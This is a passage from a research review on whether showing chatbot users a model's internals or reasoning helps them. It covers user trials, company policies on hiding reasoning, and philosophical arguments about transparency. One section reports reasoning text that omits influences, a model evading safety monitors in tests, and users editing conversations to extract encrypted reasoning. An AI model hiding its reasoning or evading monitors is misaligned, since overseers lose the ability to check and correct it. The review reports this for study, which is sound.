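In the same trial, self-rated ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale among people without a chart, and their trust rose by 0.27. Neither rose among those with a chart, and Karny and colleagues interpret this as a check on overconfidence. A significant rise in one group and none in the others does not establish that the groups differed, though the interpretation seems plausible because seeing a chart that conflicts with their expectations could make people less sure of themselves. The trust result was also the opposite of that in the 2025 trial, where people with a chart ended up with more trust than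 those without one.

### Tools that teach how a model works

Learning tools, by contrast, are meant to teach people things they can still use when they return to a chatbot that doesn't show its internals.

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a web page that runs GPT-2 in the user's browser. The page shows how text flows through the model, and users can open each part to see the calculations. They can also type their own text and change settings such as the temperature. The software divides the token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes less likely tokens more common. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. People often describe temperature as a creativity control, but raising it doesn't necessarily make the text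 more creative.

In a trial with 90 people, those who used the page understood the material better than those who read a blog post or watched a video. The page has had more than 490,000 users. However, it only teaches how such models work in general. A user can learn that attention passes information between words, but not whether the word "child" affected the advice to stay in a job.

PatchLens, by Lincroft and colleagues, addresses the second kind of question. It shows the logit lens as a grid of words and lets people drag a cell from one prompt to another to see whether the answer changes. The researchers compared it with Transformer Explainer in a trial of 61 people who had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in how it works. After using one of the tools, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

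| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |

The difference in correct answers is inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from a lead of 2.78 answers for Transformer Explainer to a lead of 0.34 for PatchLens. About a quarter of the gap came from one question about the model's weights, a word that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. People in the Transformer Explainer group also started with more interest in learning about AI. Because nobody took the test beforehand or without a tool, the trial can't show how much either tool taught.

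PatchLens users rated their understanding about as highly as the other participants did, although they answered fewer questions correctly. Their self-ratings were higher than their test results on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for Transformer Explainer users. This pattern resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, though the researchers did not test it statistically. It appeared even though people rated themselves just after taking the test.

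The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. This was partly due to the tools' design. PatchLens shows nothing until someone enters a prompt, and its tutorial suggests trying one's own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example. Still, PatchLens users made good use of the chance to write their own prompts. The tutorial had them ask the model for a favourite colour they had supposedly mentioned earlier, to show that its only information about them comes from the prompt. One participant repeated the test with a favourite pet and their mother's name.

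Other attempts to teach people about language models have had little success. Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and others in which people used an interactive lesson, read the same material as a static document, or got no lesson. Interactive lessons improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. For language models, performance got worse in every group, including the one without a lesson, which suggests the lesson may not have caused the decline, though it didn't prevent it. The lesson let people change a sentence and watch the model's guesses for a missing word. Because it covered inputs and outputs, the result is weak evidence about displays of internals.

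*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application called ELIA. One page shows which input words influenced the output, another compares the prompt with known types of task, and a third shows a graph of the model's features. On each page, a second AI model explains the charts in ordinary sentences.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Those with little experience of language models got 95% right, those with some experience 98%, and experienced users 100%. Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the written explanations helped close the gap between beginners and experts. But every student had the explanations, so their effect is unknown. The questions were also too easy for this group to reveal much of a gap. Computer science students are used to graphs and technical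 language, so the results may not apply to most chatbot users.

None of these trials measured whether people relied on AI more sensibly afterwards, and Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from other kinds of teaching. In one experiment, a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often. Knowing how a model works may therefore not be enough to tell when it is wrong. In another experiment, however, a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a chatbot's answers.

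### Unfamiliar charts

Specialists usually display the logit lens as a heatmap, a grid in which colour stands for a number. Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues gave this kind of chart to the thirteen philosophy students in their workshop. Ten were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, and participants struggled to connect the grid with the model it described. ELIA's users had the same trouble. They gave its heatmap of influential words the lowest rating for ease of use in the study, a median of 3 out of 5, and many found the main feature graph overwhelming.

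Replacing numbers with words made the material easier to read, but PatchLens users also had to learn a new interface. Ten other philosophy students tried an early version, and the nine who rated its usability gave it an average of 51.9 out of 100. The improved version scored 59.1 in the main trial. Both scores are below 68, the usual standard for an acceptable product. In their written comments, 35% of PatchLens users mentioned trouble with the controls, compared with 10% of Transformer Explainer users. Complaints about jargon and missing background knowledge came from 45% of Transformer Explainer users and 10% of PatchLens users.

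ELIA's users gave top marks for clarity to a three-dimensional plot in which each point stands for a prompt or a type of task. They could still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because the plot compresses thousands of numbers into three, and two points that look close together may be far apart in the model.

### Single cases and missed caveats

Most people who look inside a model will have one question at a time. A philosophy student in the PatchLens workshop wanted to know whether the model contained gender stereotypes, and gave it a series of male and female pairs such as "actor: actress", ending with "pilot". In several middle layers, "steward" ranked high before the model finally predicted the beginning of what was probably "copilot".

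This could be a stereotype or an accident of one prompt. Researchers would run many variations before drawing a conclusion. The student recognised the problem and was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Another student tried variations but ended up with more graphs than they could look at. Everyday users may be less careful. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which non-experts writing prompts tended to generalise from a single result.

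A result can also look informative when it isn't. If someone copies an activation in PatchLens and the answer stays the same, a specialist would know how to investigate, but a beginner can't tell whether the activation has no effect on the answer, the pair of prompts was badly chosen, or the tool is broken.

Users can easily forget a display's limits. In the 2026 Neural Transparency trial, the fixed chart described the chatbot as it was before the conversation. One participant used it to rate the chatbot afterwards and called it mildly sycophantic, though its sycophancy score had been strongly towards honesty on 10 of 13 turns. The participant's ratings had hardly changed since before the conversation and were closer to the chatbot's initial scores (error 0.50) than to its average scores (error 0.83).

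Written explanations can also make a result seem more certain than it is. ELIA checks the statements in its explanations, and between 87% and 100% of them passed, depending on the type of chart. It compares numerical claims with the data, but relies on the AI model that wrote the explanation to judge more abstract ones. In one example, the checker accepted a claim that early layers deal with the basic elements of the text because this is a well-known general principle, which doesn't show that it holds for this model and prompt. ELIA displays this reasoning next to the word "verified", but a beginner may not realise how weak it is.

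Some people became less certain after looking inside a model. One workshop participant with a background in computer science wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues consider this a healthy correction, because the people who lost confidence had started with the most and made competent observations. Several participants also said they trusted the method because of the people running the workshop, a source of trust that a website display would lack.

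### Models unlike the ones people use

Displays of internals need access to activations, so these trials used models that researchers could run themselves.

| Tool | Model in the trial |
|---|---|
| TalkTuner | Llama 2, 13 billion weights |
| Neural Transparency, 2025 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights |
| Neural Transparency, 2026 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
| Transformer Explainer | GPT-2 |
| PatchLens | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights |
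| ELIA | OLMo 2, 7 billion weights |

Some lessons, such as that a language model produces text one token at a time, carry over to commercial chatbots, but readings for particular traits don't. Karny and colleagues note that their trait vectors apply only to the model they used. A person who has learned that one chatbot becomes cold when asked about money still doesn't know how another will respond.

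A larger model would only solve part of the problem. PatchLens runs its models on remote servers, so it can use far bigger ones than a browser could. But a commercial chatbot also has standing instructions and may have a memory and a search engine, any of which could have affected an answer. Several people in the PatchLens workshop doubted that the method applied to their own questions, because the model they were examining only continued text rather than answering like an assistant. Lincroft and colleagues think designers should put as much effort into explaining how the lesson applies to people's usual chatbots.

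### Designing displays for non-experts

The trials tested whole designs, so they can't show which feature of a display helped or harmed. The researchers' advice to designers is therefore mostly informed opinion, though some of it fits the evidence better than the rest.

Designers first have to choose what to show. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest asking whether a reading is true, necessary and kind. A programmer might not enjoy seeing the system's estimate of their skill, even if it is accurate. The two also recommend emphasizing warnings and sudden changes, like a car's low-fuel light. The updating chart in Neural Transparency did something similar, but after every message it highlighted the trait that had changed most. Drivers learn to ignore a warning light that comes on every minute, so an alert should probably appear only when a change is large enough to matter.

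Plain gauges might also remind people that they are dealing with a machine. Huang and colleagues similarly advise describing internals as computation and avoiding words such as "believes" or "wants". But this may not be enough, since PatchLens shows a grid of words and probabilities, and one participant still praised its account of "how the AI thinks about each following word".

Huang and colleagues recommend progressive disclosure, which means starting with something simple and letting people ask for more. The person with the job question might first see a single sentence, then the scores behind it, then the layers. This fits the evidence that crowded displays overwhelmed people and that people mostly want explanations when something surprises them. However, the caveats may end up on a page that hardly anyone opens. Lincroft and colleagues therefore want each result to appear with a plain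 statement of what it can't show.

They also found that people reuse the questions a tutorial teaches them, so designers should choose examples worth repeating. For a chatbot that gives advice, a good example would be to change one fact and ask again. The person could remove the child from the question, or use a control like TalkTuner's to change the income the chatbot assumes, and see whether the readout and the recommendation change together.

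## What deployed AI products show their users

None of the best-known chatbots shows its activations the way the tools in these trials do. At most, users see some version of the model's reasoning text, often only a summary.

### What companies show today

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the full reasoning text of their hosted models. The clearest rules are in their documentation for app developers. OpenAI never returns the raw reasoning, and developers get a summary only if they ask for one. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, in which a different model writes the summary and developers must request it with most recent Claude models.

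Anthropic is also testing short progress updates that some models write between steps of a longer task. In one example, the update reports that a program never refreshes an expired login token and that the model is about to edit the file. These updates show users what the model is doing, which is easier to check than why it preferred one answer to another.

OpenAI treats its downloadable gpt-oss models differently, recommending in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that services running them return the full reasoning unless the developer excludes it.

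| Models | Full reasoning text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | Never | On request, if the model supports it |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and other recent Claude models | Never | On request |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Never | By default, when reasoning is on |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss models | By default | – |

These rules apply to developers, and a company's own app may show something different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says paying users can choose a level of thinking, from Instant to Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a short preamble that appears before the reasoning starts and an option to add instructions while the model works. These controls don't change how much of the reasoning users can read.

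Asking the model directly for its reasoning may not help either. Several recent Claude models may refuse to include their internal reasoning in a reply, and Anthropic categorizes such refusals as "reasoning_extraction".

### Why companies hide the reasoning

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. The company wanted to monitor the full text for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. It thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning polite or acceptable, which meant the text might contain things the company didn't want users to read. OpenAI also gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for not showing the full text.

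A company that shows reasoning to millions of people has a motive to train the model to write reasoning they like, which may make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model will do. This strengthens the argument about monitoring, because hiding the reasoning could keep it informative, though only for the company.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and let users read its full reasoning. Two weeks later, OpenAI began showing more of the reasoning of its o3-mini model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) attributed the change to pressure from DeepSeek and other rivals. TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT update adds canvas sharing and improved reasoning transparency* reported that users noticed the new text still read like a summary, and that OpenAI acknowledged the limitation.

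Anthropic showed users the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models.

Both companies now say they want to prevent distillation, training one model on the output of another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to copy the abilities of advanced models. The copies may lack Anthropic's safeguards against misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Anthropic therefore encrypts the reasoning before sending it to developers, whose software returns it with the next message so that the model can continue from it. People could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. For some accounts and models, Anthropic now rejects conversations with such edits.

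Anthropic also mentions privacy. The reasoning can contain private information, and encryption prevents a leaked transcript from exposing it.

A company can't easily show the text to someone who asks a chatbot about quitting a job while hiding it from someone who has opened thousands of accounts to copy the model.

### Why reasoning text is not a view of the internals

Even the full reasoning text is output rather than a view of the internals, and it may omit things that influenced the answer.

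Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint. Suppose a chatbot recommends quitting the job, then changes its recommendation to staying after the person adds that their brother thinks they should stay. If the chatbot's reasoning mentions the savings and the child but not the brother's opinion, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer.

Anthropic's researchers ran a test like this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions. When a hint led the model to change its answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Both models are old, so these percentages may not apply to current ones.

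More recent OpenAI evaluations measure monitorability, or how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness, because reasoning can omit many influences and still reveal a harmful plan. Even so, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

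OpenAI found that Astra could evade the company's monitors, but mostly in tests where researchers had told it to try, so the decrease doesn't mean that the model routinely hides its plans. The researchers saw no sign that it hid its reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, which suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

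The tasks that matter to everyday users may be the ones that need little reasoning. A model can probably give fluent advice about a job without reasoning in writing, in which case its reasoning text may reveal little about where the advice came from.

A model's design can also move reasoning out of the text. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in part of Astra. The technique runs activations through some of the same layers several times before the model produces a token. This saves computing power, but the repeated steps produce no text to read. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

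Outside researchers were more worried. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition math problems "entirely in its head". In 2025, Pachocki and about forty other researchers had asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines why monitorability might decline. The researchers measured how well models perform without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. A model that performs well without written reasoning has less need to write down what matters, and one that controls its written reasoning well can leave out what an observer is looking for.

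Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training also reasoned better without writing. Some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its reasoning text. The researchers call their measurements of both abilities imperfect, but expect monitoring through reasoning text to get harder as models become more capable. If they are right, publishing the full text would also become less useful to users.

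### What gets lost in a summary

Another model writes the summary of the reasoning that users see, and it can omit some of what the reasoning says. As an invented example, suppose the reasoning text mentions an important influence on the answer in 40% of cases, and the summary keeps three quarters of those mentions. Someone reading the summary then learns about the influence in only 30% of cases. The summary also can't restore anything the reasoning left out, except by guessing.

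OpenAI's models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a summary of a few sentences has to omit most of it. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. But a good summary of the main argument could omit a minor detail that the user might care about, such as a remark that they sounded anxious when they asked about quitting a job.

In one example in OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary of the model's reasoning mentions adding a hint of the city's charm and avoiding "extra fluff". The model answers, "The capital of France is Paris." A reader can't tell whether the thoughts about charm affected the answer.

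Users can't compare a summary with the original either, because neither company returns the full text. This also makes it hard for outside researchers to test how accurate the summaries are.

### Effects of reasoning text on readers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether an AI's answers were correct. Separate groups saw different kinds of explanation, including reasoning text, summaries of that text, and explanations written after the answer. The researchers simulated a situation in which people can't check the answer.

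Reasoning text and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The researchers call them "persuasive but not informative". For example, suppose showing them increased acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and of wrong answers from 40% to 55%. People would trust the AI more but be no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

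The inability to check probably mattered, since explanations reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues when they made checking easy.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning. The researchers inserted errors into chains of reasoning, and participants rated their agreement with the model's judgement and their trust in it on 7-point scales. Participants detected fewer errors when their agreement and trust were higher. Leaving out fast responses did not change the detection rates much, so people didn't miss errors just because they were rushing.

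Participants were particularly bad at noticing missing steps, possibly because people fill in unstated assumptions, as they do in ordinary conversation. Someone who reads "You have a child, so you should stay" may assume that children need a steady family income without noticing that this step is missing from the model's explanation.

The researchers chose which errors to insert but couldn't control who noticed them. The results therefore don't show whether trust made people less careful, whether people kept trusting the model because they had missed the error, or both.

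Karny and colleagues review other studies, which found that visible reasoning increased people's trust and confidence, and made them more willing to follow advice when the reasoning was correct. But trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's output, not on the quality of the reasoning. In another study, people could edit the reasoning as an interactive structure, which gave them a stronger sense of control and made them more aware of its assumptions.

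People can feel in control and still miss mistakes. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes three more specific tests of a display: whether people can see what each step does and which other steps it depends on, whether they can find the step that went wrong, and whether their trust matches the evidence in front of them. The second test seems especially useful for advice, because a person who senses that a recommendation is wrong can correct the chatbot more easily if they can point to the mistake.

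### Internals on public display

A few projects have let people outside AI companies see or change a model's internals. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude for about a day. This was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had greatly strengthened a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When someone asked how to spend $10, the chatbot suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

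Golden Gate Claude vividly demonstrated steering to people, but they used an ordinary chat window and saw no readout. The demonstration didn't test whether it helped them understand normal answers, in which no one has strengthened a feature.

Neuronpedia is a public website where visitors can look up features and see examples of text that activates them. Karny and colleagues describe it as a platform for researchers and others with a technical background. One demonstration shows the Assistant Axis, a direction that corresponds to a chatbot's usual helpful behaviour. Movement away from it predicts harmful or uncharacteristic behaviour. However, a single direction can't show much about specific traits such as flattery.

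Clarity, from Guide Labs, is more like an ordinary chatbot. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presented it in June as a research preview for invited users. An explanations panel lists the most common concepts in a conversation, and users can click on part of an answer to see the concepts behind it. Another view shows passages from the training data that resemble the text. A similar passage may not have influenced the answer, since the model might have written the same words without having seen it.

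Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept. In one demonstration, Plant and Guo asked about African wildlife, then strengthened "Marine Sea Life", and the new answer was about fish. In another, the model described a computer scientist as male, and suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral. Plant and Guo write that this makes them more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring.

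That conclusion goes too far. They showed that suppressing one concept changed one description, not that it made any hiring decision fairer. The label is also a problem for non-experts, because someone worried about sexism would probably search for "gender" and might not guess that "Person-Role Nouns" was the concept to suppress.

Clarity runs on Steerling-8B. Guide Labs trained this model to use named concepts from the start, instead of looking for concepts after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) explains the method. Software labelled the training data with more than 33,000 concepts. Before the model predicts a token, it rebuilds its activation as the sum of these labelled concepts, other concepts it discovered during training, and a remainder. The final step is linear, so each token's score is also a sum of contributions from these parts.

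Suppose the model's score for "stay" is 4.0. The concept of caution might contribute 2.1, family 0.9, a discovered concept 0.6, and the remainder 0.4. These contributions are exact, which is an advantage over readouts that only approximate a model. But they explain only the last step, and the remainder isn't tied to a named concept. They don't show how the earlier layers produced so much caution, or whether the question's nervous wording contributed to it.

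Guide Labs tested the approach on models of different sizes, with training budgets that varied about a thousandfold. It measured how accurately the models detected concepts, how well they kept concepts apart, how much of each prediction passed through concepts, and how well the concepts matched their labels. All four improved as the models grew. The interpretable models were slightly worse at predicting text than ordinary models with the same training budget, but the gap did not widen as the models got larger.

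Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks. The averages of six other open models of similar size ranged from 48.2 to 67.3, with a mean of 57.8. Steerling-8B beat two of them, though all six used at least twice as much computing power for training. This suggests that making a small model interpretable lowers its performance moderately, but it doesn't show how much performance a model as capable as the leading chatbots would lose.

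None of these measurements involved users, so they don't show whether people who have the panel can predict Clarity's answers or catch its mistakes better than people who don't. Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model".

### How often users question an answer

Experiments usually tell participants to judge an answer, whereas a chatbot user can move on without judging it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied what people do in real conversations, using 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The rest came from WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations.

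An AI model classified the users' messages. *Checking* meant asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?" *Challenging* meant disputing the answer or offering a correction, and *accepting* meant carrying on without doing either. About three quarters of the messages were replies to something that could be checked. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these 368,644 replies.

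This rate leaves out answers that received no reply, as when someone reads the advice to stay in their job and closes the window. Users checked or challenged the answer in about 22% of all 489,283 pairs. If each of the 98,007 conversations also ended with one chatbot answer that received no reply, users would have checked or challenged about 18% of all answers.

The classification was also imperfect. A human reviewer looked at a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels. Biswas and Lin didn't measure how many checks and challenges the model missed.

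Users questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned the answer at least 70.6% of the time. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. One reason may be that people who are fixing a computer can often see that the advice didn't work.

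The chatbots rarely gave users anything to check. Of their answers, 31.9% referred to research, experts or other authorities, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The method for detecting these references made many mistakes, and the records may be missing some links that users saw. Even after allowing for false detections, references to authority were roughly 10 to 20 times as common as web addresses.

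Visible reasoning text had no consistent relationship with whether people checked or challenged what the model said. Biswas and Lin compared the two behaviors with a ratio that falls below 1 when visible reasoning goes with relatively more challenges. The ratio was 0.88 in ShareChat but 1.16 in WildChat. The collections differed in their users, models and how they recorded reasoning, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. Neither ratio shows that displaying reasoning changed how many questions people asked.

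In technical conversations, expressions of uncertainty were more clearly associated with more checking relative to challenging (a ratio of 1.26). Even there, people may have asked for confirmation because the problem was difficult, not because the chatbot sounded unsure.

Transcripts also don't show private doubts or later actions, such as whether someone quit their job. A person whose reply counts as accepting may still distrust the advice, look it up elsewhere or ask a friend. Biswas and Lin did not determine whether the answers people questioned were wrong, so a high rate of scrutiny could reflect careful users, bad answers or both.

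The records also can't show what the same people would have done with a different display. To find out, a company would have to assign displays at random, for example by giving only some users a summary of the reasoning, and compare how often each group questioned right and wrong answers.

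## Whether users are owed a view of the mechanism

Whether a company owes its users a display of a model's inner workings is a moral and legal question, and an experiment on whether the display helps them would not settle it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, so their arguments need some adapting to fit a chatbot that gives advice.

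### The argument from autonomy

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that an opaque system can harm people even if its decisions are accurate and fair. In outline:

1. People are autonomous when they can shape their lives according to their own plans and goals.
2. To plan for a life-changing decision, they need to know what would affect it.
3. An opaque system hides this from them.
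4. Using opaque systems for life-changing decisions therefore undermines people's autonomy, which is a moral reason to make such systems transparent.

Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a system that selects government employees better than any other system or team of people could. Applicants can have their case reconsidered without AI, and the government takes responsibility for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to aim for high grades or a term abroad, or how much of either to give up for friends, family or learning the sitar. Making GOV-1 more accurate wouldn't help, since it is already the best available. Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for failing to get a job if they had no way of knowing how to qualify for it.

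There are also reasons to keep the criteria secret. If GOV-1 favoured graduates of expensive private universities, publishing this would mostly help people who could afford one. If it favoured members of debate clubs, students would join just to improve their applications, and membership would become a worse sign of skill in debating. Vaassen also cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who worries that experts who must justify themselves to laypeople will use only reasons that laypeople can follow. Designers might similarly give up accurate systems whose decisions are hard to explain. Vaassen accepts that these drawbacks can sometimes outweigh the value of transparency.

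The second premise is weaker for chatbots. Someone who asks whether to quit their job doesn't need the chatbot's approval to do it. But advice can undermine autonomy in another way. Vaassen discusses the philosopher John Christman's view that people who act on false beliefs a manipulator gave them aren't autonomous if they would object to how they formed those beliefs. Suppose the chatbot recommended staying because its operator earned money from employers. The person would probably object if they knew. This version of the argument supports telling people about influences they would reject, which is much less than showing them everything that happened in the model.

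### Reasons or mechanism

Vaassen doesn't think autonomy requires a view of the mechanism. People need to know which changes to the input would change the outcome, and they can know this without knowing why. For example, anyone can learn that turning a knob makes a radio louder without understanding the circuit. A rejected applicant could do nothing with the information that node 64879508 had activated node 0540324875, even if it were true.

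Some patterns aren't worth knowing. In one of Vaassen's examples, a Twitter handle without numerals raises an applicant's chances by 0.02 percent, but only for white women with a law degree from a foreign university. In another, people without a degree can get a government job only if they score above 150 on an IQ test and are firmly unwilling to believe conspiracy theories. Most applicants would learn from the second pattern that they need a degree. Researchers can look for such patterns with input-output methods.

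Someone still has to decide which changes to report. Software often looks for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, but what counts as small depends on the person. One mortgage applicant may find it easier to get a better-paid job, while another may find it easier to move to a different ZIP code. Vaassen therefore wants people to have several realistic options, but leaves open whether this is practical.

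Chatbot users can run some of these tests themselves, for example by deleting the mention of the child from the question about the job. But a message can vary in far more ways than a questionnaire, and users may never think to vary the detail that mattered. A readout could help them choose what to test. If a dashboard showed that the chatbot took a user for a teenager, the user could state their age and ask again. Comparing the two answers would show them whether age had mattered.

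The autonomy argument therefore gives users a claim to find out what would change an answer. It gives them a claim to see the model's internals only where they couldn't easily find this out another way.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should avoid the problem by using models people can read, rather than opaque ones, for important decisions. She gives three reasons in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). First, an explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Second, people shouldn't have to depend on a possibly wrong explanation when they could lose their freedom or their home. Third, for many such decisions, a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one.

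One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences. It predicts whether someone will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use.

Vaassen replies that every explanation omits details, so the risk of omitting an important one is not special to AI. A method should be judged by whether it gives the right explanations reliably enough in the setting where people use it. This is a fair point about complicated models, but it doesn't justify using a complicated model where a readable one would do as well.

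Rudin's third premise fails for general-purpose language models. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can generate discussion of topics as different as a career, a rash and a poem. Even in the model behind Clarity, only the last step of the computation is readable.

Rudin's argument can still apply to particular uses of a language model. A bank doesn't need a language model to score loan applications if a table of points works as well, and it could still have a chatbot answer questions about the table. But people might not notice the table's mistakes even though they can read it. In the experiments with apartment prices, people who could read the formula were worse at correcting its most obvious error than people who couldn't.

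### Reliability without understanding

Perhaps people don't need to understand a system that works. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medical AI in 2019:

1. It is reasonable to rely on something if there is good evidence that it works.
2. Trials can provide this evidence even if nobody knows how it works.
3. It can therefore be reasonable to rely on a well-tested AI system that nobody understands.

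Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Most patients who take it today don't know either, and they aren't careless to take it. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions the demand for interpretable systems on different grounds, arguing that people want them for further purposes, such as justifying their reliance on a system or detecting discrimination, which other methods can often serve.

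GOV-1 is a counterexample to part of this, because it is well tested and students still can't plan their lives around it. Evidence that a system is reliable can justify following its output without giving people what they need to influence that output.

The comparison with medicine also favours chatbots too much. A drug trial usually tests one substance for one condition, and the substance stays the same afterwards, whereas people ask chatbots about almost anything and companies often replace the underlying models. A trial of a chatbot would need to count right answers, and a request for advice about a job may not have one.

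London's argument is much stronger where researchers can count mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot about drug interactions might learn more from its error rate on such questions than from any readout of its internals. Tests of those internals could add to the evidence that the model is reliable, but its evaluators would need those tests more than its users would.

### The charge of a double standard

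Human decision-makers are opaque too, and Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people may be holding AI to a higher standard than they apply to each other. A hiring committee might write that an applicant's references were unconvincing, but it never describes what happened in its members' brains. If a committee only has to give reasons, and AI shouldn't have to meet a stricter standard, then applicants can ask an AI system for its reasons but not for its mechanism. In the experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues, people overestimated how well they understood human decision-makers, which suggests how a double standard could arise.

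The usual reply is that people can question a human and hold them responsible. A committee member may have to answer follow-up questions in front of colleagues who were there, and could lose their position for lying. A chatbot will also answer follow-up questions, but its answers may be wrong. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described a method it hadn't used, and it faced no penalty for the error. Responsibility has to fall on the company that made the chatbot or the organisation that used it.

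Questioning people has limits, though. Vaassen points out that committee members may systematically mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names because of biases they don't know they have. Those members could answer every question honestly without revealing the cause. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found evidence of discrimination by sending employers similar applications under different names. Researchers can run the same kind of test on an AI system much more cheaply.

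A double standard may also be justified, and Vaassen notes that Günther and Kasirzadeh defend one. One possible reason is that a prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants to one company, while thousands of companies might use the same model. Another is that engineers can record every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. These are good reasons to inspect AI more thoroughly than people, but they don't imply that each user should do the inspecting.

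Vaassen's argument can apply the same standard to people and AI. A student who can't find out what criteria a secretive committee uses has the same complaint as one who can't find out what criteria GOV-1 uses.

### Seeing, understanding and acting

In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, criticise the ideal of transparency. It rests on the assumptions that people who see inside a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can make those in charge respond. Either assumption can be wrong, so seeing inside a system doesn't by itself make anyone accountable.

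Users who are shown a model's mechanism may not understand it, and those who do may not be able to change anything. Some of the philosophy students who looked at a heatmap of a model's layers couldn't connect it with the model. Someone else could see that a chatbot took them for a poor person, understand that this affected its advice, and find that the company had no obligation to do anything about it. Companies can also use disclosure to hide things, since publishing millions of activations would reveal less to most people than one honest sentence about a known fault.

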